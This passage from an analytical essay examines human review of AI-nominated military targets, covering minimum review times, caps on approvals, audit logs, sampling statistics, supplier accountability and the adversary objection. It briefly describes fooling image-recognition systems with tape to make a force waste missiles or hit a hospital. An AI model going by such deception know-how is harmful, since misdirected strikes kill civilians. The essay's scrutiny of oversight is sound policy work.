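The number comes from research on how fast people grasp a situation. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, that their understanding improves up to about seven seconds, and that extra time then adds less. Its main evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Working out where the other cars are is much simpler than judging whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer, so an officer making that judgment might still benefit from more time after ten minutes.

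ARI also relies on the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, which fit its proposal awkwardly. It concludes from them that manual and automatic operation no longer differ meaningfully when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, and its own five-second minimum is well within that range. ARI replies that five seconds is a bare minimum, and that operators also need training and displays that show the reasons for a recommendation. It puts the time available in the Tornado case at under ten seconds, but the British inquiry put it at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the Patriot crew had about 12 times ARI's minimum and still fired on a friendly aircraft.

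The second shootdown, in which the battery fired once officers made its launchers ready, better supports requiring a pause. The US Army had kept launchers on standby since the Tornado was shot down, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A built-in five-second pause might have given the officer in charge a chance to cancel. But the Patriot would probably qualify for ARI's exemption for time-critical defences, so the rule might not have applied to either shootdown.

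The window would also change little for decision support, because it applies to autonomous attacks and people who approve targets nominated by a machine usually take longer than five seconds anyway. The Israeli officer who described himself as a rubber stamp spent about 20 seconds.

The rule would hamper the military most where an enemy jams the link to a drone. Nobody could use the five-second window, so the drone could attack only if a commander had waived it. ARI considers jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy. The waiver may therefore be more valuable than the window. It would make human approval the default and record who decided to do without it and why. If commanders signed a waiver for every flight near a jammer, though, human approval would no longer be the default there.

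### Fewer approvals and freedom to refuse

For planned strikes, a useful minimum review time would be measured in minutes. Even with a ten-minute minimum, a superior could fill a reviewer's 12-hour shift with files, and the reviewer could approve 72 targets. A cap of 20 targets per shift would allow 36 minutes for each and limit fatigue, but a force that wanted to strike 1,000 targets in a day would need 50 reviewers.

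Human Rights Watch sets no minimum review time and no cap on volume, though its demand that systems stay within users' "cognitive capacities" would imply some limit on volume. It also argues for a limit on legal grounds. Commanders must take the precautions feasible in the circumstances, but a force should not create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This argument is convincing for a long list of buildings, where the attacker chooses the pace, but much weaker when the enemy is firing missiles.

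Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who expects to be punished for saying no. Assaad and Dorsey want safeguards that preserve people's authority to question or override a nomination, and ARI wants a command culture that encourages scrutiny. Formal authority may not be enough if an officer's promotion depends on how many targets she approves. A military could leave that number out of her appraisal and send each file she refuses to a second reviewer, with a request for the missing evidence. Some lawful targets would escape in the meantime, and an overcautious officer might refuse nearly everything.

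Refusals would also help commanders judge both the software and the reviewer. Suppose 10% of the software's nominations are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, without wrongly rejecting any others. She should refuse about five nominations in 100, and the chance that she refuses none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A commander who sees 100 approvals in a row should therefore suspect that the software is much better than he thought or that she isn't really checking.

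### Records and random samples

Auditing these decisions requires records. The Senate draft would require systems to keep the data and logic behind their selection of targets. Human Rights Watch asks for traceability, and Assaad and Dorsey want designers to make systems auditable from the start. War on the Rocks points out that reviewers of the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, which is how a force learns from a mistake. Reviewers could not do this for an AI system's target nomination if nobody could follow the reasoning behind it.

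To judge the person who approved a strike, investigators need records of the machine's logic and also a log of what was on her screen, how long she had each item open, which threshold was in force and whether the software had hidden a warning. The log might protect her by proving that the warning never reached her. With such a log, investigators might have been able to settle whether AI played a part in the al-Qaim strike. Storing the data is probably cheap, but a stolen log could expose intelligence sources, so armed forces will want to restrict who sees it.

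A log is useful only if someone looks at it, and most strikes never attract an investigation. Auditors can get around this by checking approvals at random. Suppose they draw 300 from a large number of strikes and find that none was wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or higher would thus produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. (A quick approximation is to divide three by the sample size.)

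This result still allows for nearly ten mistakes a day at a thousand strikes a day. The auditors would need an error-free sample of about 3,000 to show that the rate was below 0.1%. The 1% limit is also an average over all kinds of target. If only 30 of the 300 sampled targets were family homes, the error rate for homes could be as high as 9.5%.

The bigger difficulty is that the auditors need to know the right answer, or ground truth, for all 300 cases, and in war they seldom can. The enemy may hold the area, the strike may have killed the people who could have said who they were, and armed groups don't publish membership lists. If the auditors instead reread the intelligence the approver used, they measure only whether they agree with her, and they may repeat her mistake.

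The table shows how much this matters, assuming the auditors again find no errors in 300 cases but would recognise only some of the wrong approvals.

| Share of wrong approvals the auditors would recognise | Highest error rate consistent with a clean sample (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| One in ten | 10% |

Cases that the auditors can't settle cause a similar problem. If they clear 240 targets and can't determine what the other 60 were, up to 20% of the sample may have been wrong. Leaving out the 60 would produce a reassuring figure of about 1.2%, but it would apply only to targets that are easy to check.

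A force could check its approvals more reliably by auditing some approved targets before it strikes them, while the building is still standing and a drone can watch who comes and goes. That would delay the strikes, and some targets would get away. The force could also test its reviewers by planting files with known mistakes, much as airports add images of fake weapons to baggage scans. This would measure how often reviewers catch a mistake, but not how many mistakes are in the real files.

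### Reaching designers and buyers

When an audit or a strike reveals a mistake, the easiest person to investigate is the one who approved the target. The Senate draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to MeriTalk, the House version has a programme for reporting problems that arise from developing, testing, procuring or operating AI. Both could cover cases like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship. Aviation has used reports of near misses for decades to find faults before they kill anyone, but there is no comparable evidence yet that such reporting works for targeting software.

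A list of faults doesn't require anyone to explain a death. After Minab, for example, if an investigator could read Palantir's contract and the test reports and question the officials who accepted the product, they might establish what the military had asked for and what the company had promised. Human Rights Watch observes that the way militaries license and contract for these systems makes accountability harder. It recommends audits, reviews after operations and accessible remedies for victims.

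The Pentagon could use its contracts to require suppliers to keep records and make their engineers available to investigators. Suppliers would probably charge more and try to protect their trade secrets. The military would also need far more investigators.

### When the enemy has no such rules

Military critics object that these measures help an enemy who doesn't adopt them. A side that waits for a second reviewer may lose its launchers, its ships or the war to one that fires at once. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, telling senators in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". He cited the threat from adversaries and the lessons of the war with Iran. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese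 missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He wanted rules that vary with risk and change more often.

Küsters and Conradie (2026) favour stronger oversight but take the objection seriously. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the European think tank cep, they argue that Western limits on military AI are strategically defensible only alongside international commitments that each side can verify, because otherwise the limits put the side that keeps them at a disadvantage. Such verification would be hard, because no outside inspector can see how long an officer studied a file, and no force will readily hand over its targeting logs.

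War on the Rocks replies that mistakes do military harm too. A strike on the wrong building can split a coalition, end secret peace talks or lose the trust of local people who were supplying intelligence. ARI adds the risks of killing one's own troops and escalating by accident. It also warns that enemies will learn to deceive the software. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting pieces of tape on the sign. A force without human checks may be fast, but an enemy could use similar tricks to make it waste its missiles or hit a hospital.

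Küsters and Conradie's condition seems too strict if it applies to every measure. Better testing of the Patriot's criteria could have saved allied aircrews in 2003, whatever rules Iraq followed. Signed thresholds, logs and audits add hardly any time to an attack. The objection is much stronger against longer reviews and caps on approvals, especially when the target may soon leave. A commander who lets a launcher escape could lose soldiers that night, but the damage from a mistaken strike may take months to reach his government, and he may have moved to another post by then.
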